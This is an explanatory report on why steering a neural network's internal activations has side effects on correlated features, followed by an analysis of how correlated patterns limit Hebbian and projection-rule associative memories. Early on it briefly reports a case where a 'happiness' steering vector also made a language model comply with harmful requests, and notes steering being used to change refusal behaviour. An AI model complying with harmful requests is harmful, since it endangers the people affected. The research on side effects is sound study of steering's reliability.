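# Correlated features and the side effects of steering neural network representations

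## What features, correlation and steering mean

Activation steering changes what a neural network does by altering the numbers inside it while it runs, without retraining it. Researchers have found that in many networks, including the large language models behind chat assistants, a property of the input, such as its language or tone, often corresponds to a single direction in the space of the network's internal states. Steering relies on these directions, since pushing the state along one tends to strengthen the matching behaviour and deleting one tends to weaken it. People have used the method to shift a model's sentiment, truthfulness, personality and willingness to refuse harmful requests.

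Steering rarely changes only its target. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from 2023 in which a "happiness" vector also made a model comply with harmful requests. That was a side effect, meaning a change in any feature or behaviour other than the intended one. One suspected cause is correlation in the training data. Beards occur with neckties in photographs, and Dallas occurs with Texas in text. A network that learns from such data may link the two properties in its representations, or a researcher who tries to extract one may also pick up some of the other. It is hard to tell how much correlation contributes to side effects, and whether anyone could have predicted them, without first distinguishing a few concepts.

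### Activations, features and directions

A network processes its input in layers. A layer's activations are the values of its neurons, so a layer with d neurons has an activation vector h with d entries. Most language models are transformers, and researchers usually intervene on a transformer's residual stream. This is a running vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and every layer adds its output to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write this vector as the input embedding plus everything that earlier components have added. Anything a researcher adds at layer 15 therefore reaches every later layer, along with whatever the layers in between compute from it.

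A feature is a property of the input, for example that the text is a question or that it is about dogs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, define it as a function from texts to numbers. By that definition, a feature depends only on the text and exists whether or not any network represents it. Barez and colleagues instead use the word for the geometric structure inside the network. This report uses separate names for the property and the structure because correlation is a relation between properties, while overlap is a relation between directions. A feature direction, written w_A for a feature A, is the direction in activation space along which a network represents A.

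According to the linear representation hypothesis, activations are approximately a weighted sum of such directions, h = x_A w_A + x_B w_B + …, where x_A is the strength of A in the given input. The inner product w_A·h then gives a reading of A. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, which covers all features, from a weak one, which covers some. The strong version looks false because, for instance, language models represent the days of the week around a circle. The weak version has a lot of support, though results depend on the choice of feature. In a network trained on games of Othello, linear probes told white stones from black ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but told the current player's stones from the opponent's with 99%. How often terms appear together in the data seems to matter too. The survey lists linear representations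 for common pairings, such as country and capital, and none for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. Only d directions can be mutually orthogonal in d dimensions, but the number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with d. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, which means that other features contribute to the reading of a given feature. Interference stays tolerable while few features are active at once.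 Garg and colleagues proved that if at most k features are active in any input, about k² log m neurons are enough to store m features and read each of them linearly.

Superposition makes single neurons hard to interpret, so researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It computes the weights z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and the reconstruction ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. Training reduces the squared error between h and ĥ, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps most entries of z at zero. Each column of W_dec is a candidate feature direction, learned without labelled examples. These directions can be used for steering. For example, amplifying one for the Golden Gate Bridge made Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet turn its answers towards the bridge.

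### Adding a direction and deleting one

Steering by addition replaces the activations h with

h' = h + αv,

where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. Conventions for α differ. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, scale v to length one and make the push proportional to the length of each token's activation vector. Hiramatsu and colleagues also scale v to length one, but fix the push at a multiple of the average length of the activations in their contrast set. A given α in one experiment may be a much harder shove than the same α in another, which is worth remembering when two studies report different amounts of damage.

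Ablation removes a direction, usually by projection. For v of length one,

h' = h − (v·h)v,

and afterwards v·h' = 0. Addition pushes every input by the same amount (at fixed α), whereas the amount that ablation takes away depends on how far h already pointed along v.

Both operations need a vector, and the simplest recipe is the difference of means. One collects inputs with feature A and inputs without it, averages the activations in each group, and subtracts:

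v = mean(h | A) − mean(h | not A).

The method needs no training. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) compared it with other ways of finding a "truth" direction in language models. It classified statements about as accurately as the others, and its directions had more influence on the models' outputs.

### Correlation, overlap and causal effect

Features A and B are correlated in a dataset if B is more common among inputs with A than among inputs without it. A natural measure is δ = P(B | A) − P(B | not A). Steering usually involves at least two datasets, the one the network learned from, often a large part of the internet, and the one the researcher used to build the steering vector, perhaps a few hundred prompts. A and B can be strongly correlated in the first and independent in the second, or the reverse.

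The overlap between two features is the inner product of their directions, w_A·w_B, which is the cosine of the angle between them when both directions have length one. Correlation between features does not by definition imply overlap. Low overlap is weaker evidence than it looks that two features are separate, because even random vectors are nearly orthogonal when there are thousands of dimensions. Lee and colleagues raise this point against some claims about the geometry of concepts.

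The causal effect of A on B is what happens to B when somebody changes A and leaves everything else alone. Only an intervention measures it directly. Changing A may alter B even if changing B does nothing to A. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that any symmetric similarity measure, such as cosine, must make the same prediction for both directions.

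Two concepts can be correlated even if each can vary without the other. For example, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations of language and gender. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) reviews a framework by Park and colleagues in which two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values makes sense. In that framework, a correct vector for one concept doesn't affect concepts that are causally separable from it. The definition doesn't depend on how often each combination occurs. A corpus could contain "reine" nine times as often as "roi", and language and gender would be heavily correlated but still causally separable.

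Steering one feature can have the side effect of changing a correlated feature. This can happen because their directions overlap, because the steering vector mixes the two features, or because later layers compute one feature from the other.

### When the directions overlap

Suppose a researcher has found w_A exactly. Adding αw_A changes the reading of B from w_B·h to w_B·(h + αw_A), so the reading moves by

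α(w_A·w_B).

In the pentagon, neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart and have a cosine of about 0.31, while non-neighbouring corners have a cosine of about −0.81. Strengthening one of the five features by α therefore raises the raw readings of two others by about 0.31α and lowers those of the remaining two by about 0.81α, before any later nonlinearity is applied. Ablating w_A also removes whatever part of w_B lies along w_A.

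During training, a network may learn directions that are closer together for correlated features, which tend to occur together. Experiments are needed to determine whether this happens and how much closer the directions are.

Orthogonality is the usual ideal, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists it as the property under which changing one feature leaves the others untouched. Garg and colleagues show that this is not quite the right condition, because the vector that represents a feature need not be the vector that a later layer uses to read it. For example, the feature vectors w_A = (1, 0) and w_B = (0.6, 0.8) have an inner product of 0.6, but a layer could read B with the probe (0, 1.25), which gives 1 for w_B and 0 for w_A. Adding αw_A would then leave the reading of B unchanged. The effect of steering on another feature depends on the inner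 product between the added direction and the direction along which the rest of the network reads that feature. The cosine between the two feature directions is sometimes a poor approximation of this.

### When the vector is a mixture

Now let w_A and w_B be perfectly orthogonal, each of length one, and let each feature be either absent or present with strength 1. Suppose B is present in 80% of the examples with A and in 20% of those without. Write r for the average of everything else in the activations, and assume it is the same in both groups. Then

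mean(h | A) = w_A + 0.8w_B + r

mean(h | not A) = 0.2w_B + r

and the difference is v = w_A + 0.6w_B. In general the coefficient on w_B is δ. Adding αv strengthens A by α and B by 0.6α, although the network keeps the two features entirely separate. Collecting more examples of the same kind does not help, because the 0.6 is a property of the sample's composition and not noise. If the directions also overlap, the contributions add, and the reading of B moves by α(δ + w_A·w_B).

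The same arithmetic shows that extracted vectors can exaggerate how much two features overlap in the network. If A and B are equally common, the vector for B comes out as w_B + 0.6w_A, and the cosine between the two extracted vectors is 1.2/1.36, or about 0.88. Someone who saw only these vectors would conclude that the network stores A and B in almost the same place. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in image classifiers. In a collection of celebrity photographs, attributes that often appeared together, such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones", had similar extracted vectors. The paper's method made the vectors nearly orthogonal while mostly preserving how well each one detected its attribute. This suggests that much of the similarity came from the extraction, though it does not show how the classifiers use those directions.

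Mixing can be stronger in one direction than the other. If A occurs in only one example in ten, and B still occurs in 80% of examples with A and 20% of those without it, a vector for A still contains 0.6 of w_B, but a vector for B contains only 0.28 of w_A. Unequal side effects therefore don't prove that one feature drives the other inside the network. Side effects of opposite sign would be stronger evidence, because overlap alone or mixing alone would give both side effects the same sign.

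Marks and Tegmark's comparison with logistic regression illustrates the difference between overlap and correlation. They imagine a truth direction and a second feature whose direction overlaps with it, meaning the two are not orthogonal, in data where the second feature varies independently of truth. Logistic regression tilts its direction to avoid interference from the second feature and so misses the truth direction. The difference of means recovers it, because the second feature is equally common among true and false statements and cancels. If the second feature were correlated with truth, it would not cancel, and the method would fail. Their own data contain such a correlation. For simple statements that a city is in a country, truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that the model LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text, so a "truth" vector from those statements might partly be a "likely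 text" vector. For the negated statements, the correlation was −0.63. They trained on both sets because pooling them lets the unwanted part largely cancel.

For example, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (Ekin and Gandelsman, 2026) describes steering an image generator with an age vector built from prompts in which the old people were mostly men. This made people look older but also changed their apparent gender. Using prompts about "a young person" and "an old person", and averaging only over the words for age, gave a cleaner edit.

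Xenos and colleagues introduced such a confound on purpose. They took ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering, and built one dataset with natural topic proportions and another of equal size in which about 90% of the examples came from a single topic. Their steering vector was the mean for the target concept minus the average of all the concept means. With the skewed data, the vector's cosine with the topic direction reached 0.849, and its steering score, which combines concept expression, instruction-following and fluency, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. When they used the topic labels to subtract the vector's component along the topic direction, the score rose to 0.583, slightly above its original value, so in this experiment that component accounted for essentially all the loss.

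Balanced data may not always be enough to prevent bias. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) describes steering vectors built from multiple-choice questions in which the desired answer appeared equally often under each option letter. The vectors' effect still varied considerably with the letter of the desired answer. No correlation in the extraction data can explain this, so the bias must have come from elsewhere, perhaps the model.

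Sparse autoencoders don't need labelled groups, but they can also mix features. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained one with a single dictionary entry on data containing two features with orthogonal directions. The first feature was present a quarter of the time, and the second appeared in a fifth of those cases and never without the first. The entry learned a blend of the two, because blending reduces the reconstruction error. Its cosine similarity with the first feature was about four times its cosine similarity with the second. When they made the features negatively correlated, the blend contained a negative amount of the second. When the autoencoder had an entry for each feature, and the features were correlated but the second could also appear without the first, it recovered both directions. Chanin and colleagues expect the dictionaries for real language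 models to be too small to have an entry for every feature.

### When later layers compute one feature from the other

Steering A can disturb B even when the vector is pure and the feature directions are orthogonal, because a network also computes features from one another. When A is good evidence for B, training rewards inferring B from A, and the learned inference runs whether A came from the input or from a steering vector. For example, a later layer might read the value of A, halve it and add that much of w_B. Adding αw_A before that layer then raises B by 0.5α after it, but adding αw_B doesn't change A, so the effect is one-way even though the correlation that led to it is symmetric.

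*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers identified groups of features for "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin", and inhibited each group in turn by setting it to a negative multiple of its original value. Inhibiting "Dallas" lowered "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" lowered "say a capital" but left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This example was selected as a success, and the paper reports that the method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. Part of the agreement between features is built into the technique, so the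 changed answer is the best evidence. Still, the effects of inhibition followed the order of the computation. Suppressing either "capital" or "Texas" barely affected the other, even though both feed into the answer and must often appear together in text.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives a formula that covers this case and the overlapping one together. Let φ_B(h) be the strength of B at a later layer, as a function of the activations h at the layer where the steering happens. For a small push,

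φ_B(h + αv) − φ_B(h) ≈ α ∇φ_B(h)·v.

The gradient ∇φ_B(h) points in the direction along which a small change to h most affects the later value of B. If the layers in between only read B along w_B, the gradient equals w_B, and with v = w_A the formula reduces to α(w_A·w_B). Otherwise the gradient includes every path by which the network computes B, and it can vary between inputs. Duan offers the formula only as motivation. It is an approximation for small α, and steering in practice often uses large values.

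Each account implies a prediction that an experiment could contradict. If side effects come mainly from overlap between feature directions, the cosines between those directions should rank the side effects by size, and that ranking should hold when the directions are extracted from different data. If the steering vectors are mixtures of features, rebalancing the examples used to extract them should remove most of the side effects. If later layers are responsible, neither cosines nor co-occurrence counts will predict the side effects well without some estimate of how the steering change propagates through the network. Experiments should therefore test whether side effects are best predicted by the correlation in the data, the overlap of the directions, or an estimate of the causal effect, each measured before steering.

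## Storing correlated patterns in a Hebbian memory

The Hopfield network is a simple model of memory in which one can calculate how much interference correlated data causes. It stores whole patterns of activity instead of single features, but overlaps between stored patterns affect recall much as overlaps between feature directions affect the reading of a feature. Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, wanted a memory that recovers a complete item from part of it, such as a full bibliographic reference from one author's name and the year.

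### Signal and crosstalk

The network has N neurons, each with the value +1 or −1, and every pair of neurons has a connection of strength w_ij. To recall something, one sets the neurons to a cue and then updates them repeatedly. At each update a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and takes their sign:

x_i ← sign(Σ_j w_ij x_j).

A pattern is stored if and only if a network in that state stays there. A useful memory also returns to the pattern from nearby states, so an incomplete cue is enough to recall it.

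The weights come from the Hebbian rule, which takes its name from Donald Hebb's proposal of 1949 that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. For p patterns ξ¹, …, ξᵖ, the rule is

w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ,

with no connection from a neuron to itself. Each pattern raises the weight between two neurons that agree in it and lowers the weight between two that disagree. The rule adds every pattern in the same way, whatever the memory already contains, so it makes no allowance for patterns that resemble one another.

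Now suppose the network is in pattern ν. Substituting the weights into the input of neuron i and changing the order of the sums gives

u_i = ξ_i^ν + Σ_{μ≠ν} q_μν ξ_i^μ, where q_μν = (1/N) Σ_j ξ_j^μ ξ_j^ν.

(This ignores small corrections from the missing self-connections.) The first term is the signal, which has the right sign and size 1. The remaining sum is the crosstalk, to which every other pattern contributes its value at neuron i, weighted by its overlap q_μν with the pattern being recalled. If all the patterns were orthogonal, there would be no crosstalk.

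Sarup and Seok (2017) point out in *Dynamic Capacity Estimation in Hopfield Networks* that crosstalk can also help, because it may have the same sign as the signal. A neuron flips only when the crosstalk opposes the signal and is larger than 1. Opposing crosstalk of 0.9 does no damage, because the neuron takes only the sign of the total. A purely linear memory lacks this protection. In Hopfield's example, the cue is made of 0.6 of one stimulus and 0.4 of another. A linear memory produces a blend of the two outputs in the same proportions, while his network will usually settle on the first output.

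### How many independent patterns fit

If every value is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the others, the overlap between two patterns averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√N. The crosstalk is a sum of p − 1 such terms with random signs, so it also averages zero, with a standard deviation of √((p−1)/N). For 50 patterns in 1,000 neurons, this is about 0.22, so the crosstalk has to exceed 4.5 standard deviations to flip a neuron, which happens about three times in a million. With 10,000 neurons, the standard deviation would be 0.07.

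In Hopfield's simulations with 100 neurons, five random patterns were almost always stable. With 15, about half the patterns led to stable states with fewer than five errors, and the rest led to states quite unlike the starting pattern. He estimated that a network of N neurons can store about 0.15N patterns. In 1985, Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky used statistical physics to refine this limit to the standard figure of 0.138N. Below that limit, fewer than 1.5% of the neurons in a recalled pattern are wrong on average, according to Tyulmankov (2024), in *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity*. At the limit, the spread of the crosstalk is 0.37 and the first update gets about 0.4% of the neurons wrong. These errors change the inputs of the other neurons, which causes a few more errors. With slightly more patterns, the errors keep growing and the network loses nearly all its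 patterns at once.

Fewer patterns can be stored if recall must be exact. The chance of an error at one neuron is roughly exp(−N/2p), so a pattern has fewer than one expected error if N exp(−N/2p) < 1, or p < N/(2 log N), where log is the natural logarithm. *On the capacity of a new model of associative memory* (2014) cites a proof by Anton Bovier that this limit is in a certain sense optimal. Requiring all the patterns together to be exact halves the guaranteed number to about N/(4 log N). With 1,000 neurons, the three formulas give 138 patterns with a few errors, 72 for exact recall of a given pattern, and 36 for exact recall of all of them.

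These formulas use only the network's size, but the crosstalk depends on the patterns and can be computed from them. Sarup and Seok built an estimator that updates the crosstalk as each new pattern arrives and signals when the crosstalk is about to flip a neuron. On independent random patterns in networks of 1,000 to 10,000 neurons, its estimates were 93–97% accurate on average, whereas N/(4 log N) gave only a little over half the true capacity.

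### Patterns with a shared bias

Suppose instead that each neuron has a mean activity of m, so that it is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2. With m = 0.3, a neuron is +1 in 65% of the patterns. Real data often have such a bias. For example, a pixel may be dark in most images.

Even if the patterns are otherwise random, the bias makes them resemble one another. At each neuron the product of the values in two patterns averages m², so the overlap between any two patterns is near m² however many neurons there are. Each of the p − 1 other patterns then contributes about m² times a value that itself averages m, and the crosstalk acquires a mean of about

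(p − 1)m³.

This expression does not depend on N. For 50 patterns with m = 0.3, the mean crosstalk is 49 × 0.027, or about 1.3, compared with a signal of 1. At a neuron whose correct value is −1, the average input is therefore −1 + 1.3 = +0.3, which has the wrong sign. Because the crosstalk varies between neurons, with a standard deviation of about 0.6, only about two thirds of the neurons that should be −1 flip at the first update. These make up nearly a quarter of the network. The same number of unbiased patterns in 1,000 neurons would cause almost no errors.

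Adding neurons would not change the mean crosstalk. It would not reduce most of the spread either, because most of the spread comes from the number of patterns in which a given neuron happens to be +1. The mean crosstalk equals the signal once there are 1/m³ other patterns, which is 37 for m = 0.3 and 8 for m = 0.5. This agrees with Tyulmankov's statement that the Hebbian rule can store at most a constant number of biased patterns, regardless of the number of neurons.

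The failure comes from the Hebbian rule rather than the data. Tyulmankov notes that each correlated pattern carries less information of its own, so in principle more of them should fit. The pseudo-inverse rule does better because it removes the crosstalk between linearly independent patterns, and Elizabeth Gardner showed that the best possible weights could store 2N independent patterns and even more correlated ones.

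### Correlation across patterns and across neurons

Before 1998, some researchers had argued, from patterns biased toward one value, that the number of correlated patterns a Hopfield network can store does not grow with the number of neurons, N. Others had argued that correlation could only raise the capacity. In *On the Storage Capacity of Hopfield Models with Correlated Patterns*, Löwe (1998) set out to show that the number can grow with N when the correlation has a different form. In his model every neuron is +1 half the time, so there is no bias. The values are correlated because they form a Markov chain, a sequence in which each value depends only on the one before. Each value equals its predecessor with probability c, and c = 0.5 gives independent patterns.

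The chain can run across the neurons or across the patterns. In the first case, which Löwe calls spatial correlation, neighbouring neurons tend to agree within a pattern, like neighbouring pixels in an image, but different patterns are independent. In the second, which he calls semantic correlation, each pattern resembles the one before it, like successive frames of a film, but different neurons are independent. For both kinds he gave lower bounds on the capacity, proportional to N/log N for exact recall and to N if small errors are acceptable.

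Spatial correlation lowers the bounds. For exact recall of all patterns at once, the guaranteed number is N/(γ log N) with

γ = 2(c² + (1 − c)²)/(c(1 − c)).

This gives γ = 4 for independent patterns and about 18 for c = 0.9. For N = 1,000, the formula gives 36 independent patterns but only 8 with c = 0.9, although the theorem strictly concerns the limit of large N. Capacity falls because two patterns made of long runs agree or disagree in whole blocks. Their overlap still averages zero, but it varies more, as if the network had 4.6 times fewer neurons. Adding neurons reduces this variation, but not the overlap from a shared bias. *Effect of spatial correlations on Hopfield Neural Network and Dense Associative Memories* (2022) also found, by calculation and simulation, that the critical number of patterns per neuron falls as spatial correlation increases.

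With semantic correlation, the expected overlap between patterns k steps apart is (2c − 1)^k. For c = 0.9 this is 0.8 for adjacent patterns, 0.64 at two steps and about 0.11 at ten. Each pattern therefore has substantial overlap with only a few others, however long the sequence is. Biased patterns are worse because every pair overlaps, so each new pattern adds to the mean crosstalk of all the others.

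As semantic correlation gets stronger, Löwe's bound for exact recall rises, while his bound for recall with small errors falls. He noticed this apparent contradiction and suggested that the different definitions of storage might explain it. But the bound for exact recall seems to be wrong when the correlation is strong. With c = 0.9, about 1% of the neurons in a pattern differ from their values in both the previous pattern and the next one. At such a neuron, those two patterns contribute −0.8 each, outweighing the signal of 1, and more distant patterns on average push in the same direction. The neuron flips, so the pattern isn't exactly stable, and a larger network has more such neurons. This objection doesn't affect the bounds for spatial correlation.

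By the same calculation, a neuron that agrees with both neighbouring patterns, as about 81% do, gets an extra 1.6 of input towards its stored value. Crosstalk between similar patterns therefore strengthens the parts they share and erases the parts unique to one of them.

### Recovering a pattern from noisy copies

That is a defect when the goal is to recall a particular frame of the film, but it can be useful when the goal is to find what many examples share. Agliari, Duarte Mourão and colleagues (2026) studied this second task in *Spectral criteria for generalization in unsupervised Hebbian nets*. They started with independent random patterns, the archetypes, and made M noisy copies of each. Every value in a copy matches the archetype with probability (1 + r)/2, so r = 1 means perfect copies and r = 0 means pure noise. They asked whether a network that stores only the copies can recall the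 archetypes.

A copy overlaps with its archetype by about r, and two copies of the same archetype overlap by about r². When the network is in the archetype's state, each copy pushes every neuron towards the copy's own value with a strength of about r. Because those values also match the archetype only to the extent r, each copy contributes r² towards the archetype on average. The M copies together give a signal of about r²M, on a scale where a single stored pattern gives 1. The copies' shared pull towards the archetype strengthens its recall, though it would be crosstalk if the network were recalling a single copy. With r = 0.6, a fifth of the values in every copy are wrong, but 20 copies produce a combined signal of 7.2.

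The other archetypes and their copies still interfere. Agliari and colleagues analysed this interference through the eigenvalues of the weight matrix, which measure how strongly the network amplifies different directions of activity. When the copies are numerous or accurate enough, the eigenvalues split into two groups, and the directions in the upper group correspond closely to the archetypes. Otherwise the groups merge and the archetypes don't stand out from the noise. The paper's formula for the boundary between these cases gives a critical r of about 0.34 when there is one archetype for every ten neurons and 50 copies of each. At that r, a third of the values in each copy are wrong.

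In simulations with 1,000 neurons, the researchers started the network near a stored copy and let it run until it settled. When there were fewer copies in total than neurons, the split in the eigenvalues predicted well whether the network would reach the archetype. When there were more copies than neurons, the plain Hebbian rule failed in part of the region where, according to the formula, it could succeed, though a regularised version could succeed up to the boundary. When the copies were noisy, 0.138 archetypes per neuron was only an upper limit.

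Stojnic (2026), in *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns*, closed most of that gap for the plain rule. He derived an estimate of the capacity as an explicit function of M and r by replacing a difficult random optimisation problem with a simpler one. Over the whole range of r, the estimate closely matched simulations of 1,000 neurons storing 2,000 copies in total, which started from states with an overlap of 0.95 with an archetype. It also agreed with the formula of Agliari and colleagues for noisy copies, where that formula was already accurate, and was more accurate for less noisy ones. For perfect copies it gives 0.1379 archetypes per neuron, the known value for independent patterns.

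The 2,000 correlated patterns are about 14 times the limit for independent patterns, and far too many for the network to recover individually. It can still recover the archetypes behind them if there are few enough archetypes and the patterns resemble them closely enough.

### When the average overlap is the same

Dense associative memories reduce crosstalk by giving less weight to patterns with low overlap. Another pattern's contribution is proportional to its overlap in the classical network, but roughly proportional to the overlap raised to the power n − 1 in a dense memory of degree n. A pattern with an overlap of 0.5 therefore contributes about 0.002 in a dense memory of degree 10, compared with 0.5 in the classical network. This greatly increases capacity, but the capacity formulas generally assume independent patterns.

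Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, tested dense memories with 784 neurons on black-and-white versions of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and on random patterns with independent pixels and an adjustable bias. They selected sets of 50 patterns with a given average separation (the number of pixels in which two patterns differ) and searched for the largest number of patterns that the memory could recall perfectly. Fixing the average separation also fixes the average overlap. MNIST digits, for example, differ in about 112 pixels on average, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.71.

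Capacity grew exponentially with separation for both kinds of data. But at equal separation, the memory stored slightly fewer digits than random patterns, and the difference increased with the degree n. Average overlap was therefore the main factor in capacity, but not the only one.

Bielmeier and Friedland attribute the difference to correlation between pixels and leave the mechanism to future work. One plausible mechanism is that correlated pixels make the overlaps more variable, as in Löwe's model. Two images of a 1 may be nearly identical while images of a 1 and a 0 have little in common, whereas random patterns with the same bias all have similar overlaps. A high power gives most weight to the closest pairs, so variable overlaps would do more harm as n increases. The experiment can't test this explanation because it held only the average fixed.

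### Predicting interference from measured overlaps

A formula that uses each overlap separately avoids this problem. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues derived one in *A Geometry-Based Capacity Theory for Finite-Feature Associative Memory* (2026), for a Hebbian memory that returns the value stored with a key when that key is presented. In their notation, N is the number of stored items, not neurons. The memory converts each key k_j into a list of R random features, φ(k_j), then multiplies each list by its value v_j and adds up the products. R sets the size of the memory. The inner product of two feature lists approximates a chosen measure of similarity, K_ij, which is 1 for identical keys and near 0 for very different ones.

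Presenting key i returns

v_i + Σ_{j≠i} K̂_ij v_j,

where K̂_ij is the approximate similarity. This has the same form as the input to a Hopfield neuron, with a signal and a sum of other items weighted by overlap. Suppose the values are random vectors of length one and nearly orthogonal to each other. The returned vector then has a component of about 1 along the correct value, and its squared length is 1 plus the sum of the squared K̂_ij. Each squared K̂_ij averages K_ij² plus a sampling error of about 1/R. The cosine between the returned vector and the correct value is therefore approximately

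C_i ≈ 1/√(1 + (N − 1)/R + Σ_{j≠i} K_ij²).

The term (N − 1)/R is noise from using a finite number of random features. A larger memory reduces it, just as extra neurons reduce the noise for independent patterns in a Hopfield network. The sum of squared overlaps is structural interference, which doesn't shrink as the memory grows. When this interference is negligible, R must be about 9.3 times N to reach a cosine of 0.95. An item whose structural interference exceeds 0.108 can't reach 0.95 with a memory of any size.

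Zhang and colleagues tested the formula on image representations from trained networks. In one experiment, the image classifier ResNet50 converted 4,096 photographs into 2,048-dimensional vectors. The average structural term was 1.66, which limited the average cosine to 0.65. After they subtracted the mean vector from every representation, the structural term fell to 0.05 and the limit rose to 0.98. Whitening, which also equalises the variance in different directions, raised the limit to 0.996 while reducing the vectors to 256 dimensions. Most of the interference came from a component that all the images shared, much like the bias in the Hopfield example. The measured overlaps predicted these differences, which correlation in the images alone could not have done because the photographs were the same throughout.

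The formula's average error in the cosine was 0.004 over 72 combinations of image network, preprocessing, similarity scale and memory size, with no parameters fitted to the recall results. Without the structural term, the error was 0.29. In a set of brain and pelvis scans, a memory of 120 slices had a lower average limit when it stored five adjacent slices from each of 24 patients than when it stored one slice from each of 120 patients. This held in all eight combinations of body part, scan type and image network.

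### When the stored values are correlated

The formula assumes unrelated values, but real values often resemble one another. If G_jl is the inner product of values j and l, the exact limit for an infinitely large memory becomes

C_i = a_i/√b_i, with a_i = Σ_j K_ij G_ij and b_i = Σ_j Σ_l K_ij K_il G_jl.

For a finite memory, Zhang and colleagues add (N − 1)/R to b_i as an approximation. The numerator includes the part of the other returned values that happens to point towards the correct one. The denominator includes how much the unwanted values reinforce each other.

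The 50 biased patterns show why the second effect matters. In a Hopfield network, each pattern serves as both key and value. With overlaps of 0.09, the sum of squared overlaps is 49 × 0.0081, or about 0.40. The formula for unrelated values then gives a cosine of 0.85 between a pattern and the input it produces, while the formula for correlated values gives 0.71. The unwanted contributions all share the bias, so they add up where unrelated ones would partly cancel, and the squared overlaps alone would underestimate the damage.

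Zhang and colleagues found that the correction was also necessary for real data. When the keys came from one image network and the values from another, the formula for unrelated values was off by 0.113 on average, and the formula for correlated values by 0.004. They also shuffled the values among the keys, which kept the correlations between values but broke their connection with the keys. For the image networks DINOv2 and CLIP, the original pairing gave a higher limit than all 200 shuffled versions in each of 24 conditions, by 0.03 on average. Interference lowers the cosine less when items with similar keys also have similar values, because the memory then returns a blend of values that resemble the right one, so a high cosine doesn't guarantee that one can tell the item from its neighbours.

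All these tests queried the memory with an exact stored key. The formulas do not cover shifting a key in some direction, which is closer to what steering does to a network's activations.

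## Memories whose weights are fitted to correlated patterns

The harm from correlation depends heavily on the learning rule. The pseudo-inverse rule and Gardner's optimal weights both handle correlated patterns better than the Hebbian rule, but in different ways and with different drawbacks.

### The projection rule

Kanter and Sompolinsky analysed the standard remedy in *Associative recall of memory without errors* (1987), building on a model by Personnaz and colleagues. The projection rule, also known as the pseudo-inverse rule, starts from the overlaps q_μν between all pairs of patterns. It treats them as a matrix, inverts it, and sets the weights to

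w_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ Σ_ν ξ_i^μ (q⁻¹)_μν ξ_j^ν.

If the patterns are orthogonal, q is the identity matrix and this is just the Hebbian rule.

Yampolskaya and Mehta (2025), in *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, explain the projection rule by comparing two ways of reading a pattern from the network's state. The raw reading m_μ is the overlap between the state and pattern μ. When two patterns are alike, a state near one of them gives a high raw reading for both. The decorrelated reading, Σ_ν (q⁻¹)_μν m_ν, corrects for this. It is the coefficient of pattern μ when the state is written as a weighted sum of the stored patterns plus a remainder orthogonal to all of them. The projection rule's weights multiply each pattern by its decorrelated reading and add up the results, so they return any stored pattern unchanged and remove whatever is orthogonal to all the patterns.

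Take two patterns with an overlap of 0.5, which means that they agree at 75% of the neurons. With the network in the state of the first pattern, the Hebbian rule gives the neurons the input

ξ¹ + 0.5ξ².

This has size 1.5 where the patterns agree and 0.5 at the quarter of neurons where they differ. The signs are still right, so the network recalls the pattern, but where the patterns differ, further opposing crosstalk above 0.5 would cause an error.

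Under the projection rule, the inverse of the overlap matrix has 4/3 on the diagonal and −2/3 off it. Multiplying the raw readings, 1 and 0.5, by this inverse gives decorrelated readings of 4/3 − 1/3 = 1 for the first pattern and −2/3 + 2/3 = 0 for the second. The weights return only the first pattern, and the input to every neuron has size 1.

The same cancellation works for any linearly independent patterns, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. N neurons allow at most N such patterns, so the maximum capacity is one pattern per neuron, compared with 0.138 for the Hebbian rule. But the memory is of little use near that maximum. In simulations with up to 400 neurons, Kanter and Sompolinsky found that the farthest the network could start from a pattern and still reach it shrank to zero as the number of patterns approached N. With N independent patterns, every possible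 state is a weighted sum of them, so the projection leaves every state unchanged, including any errors in it.

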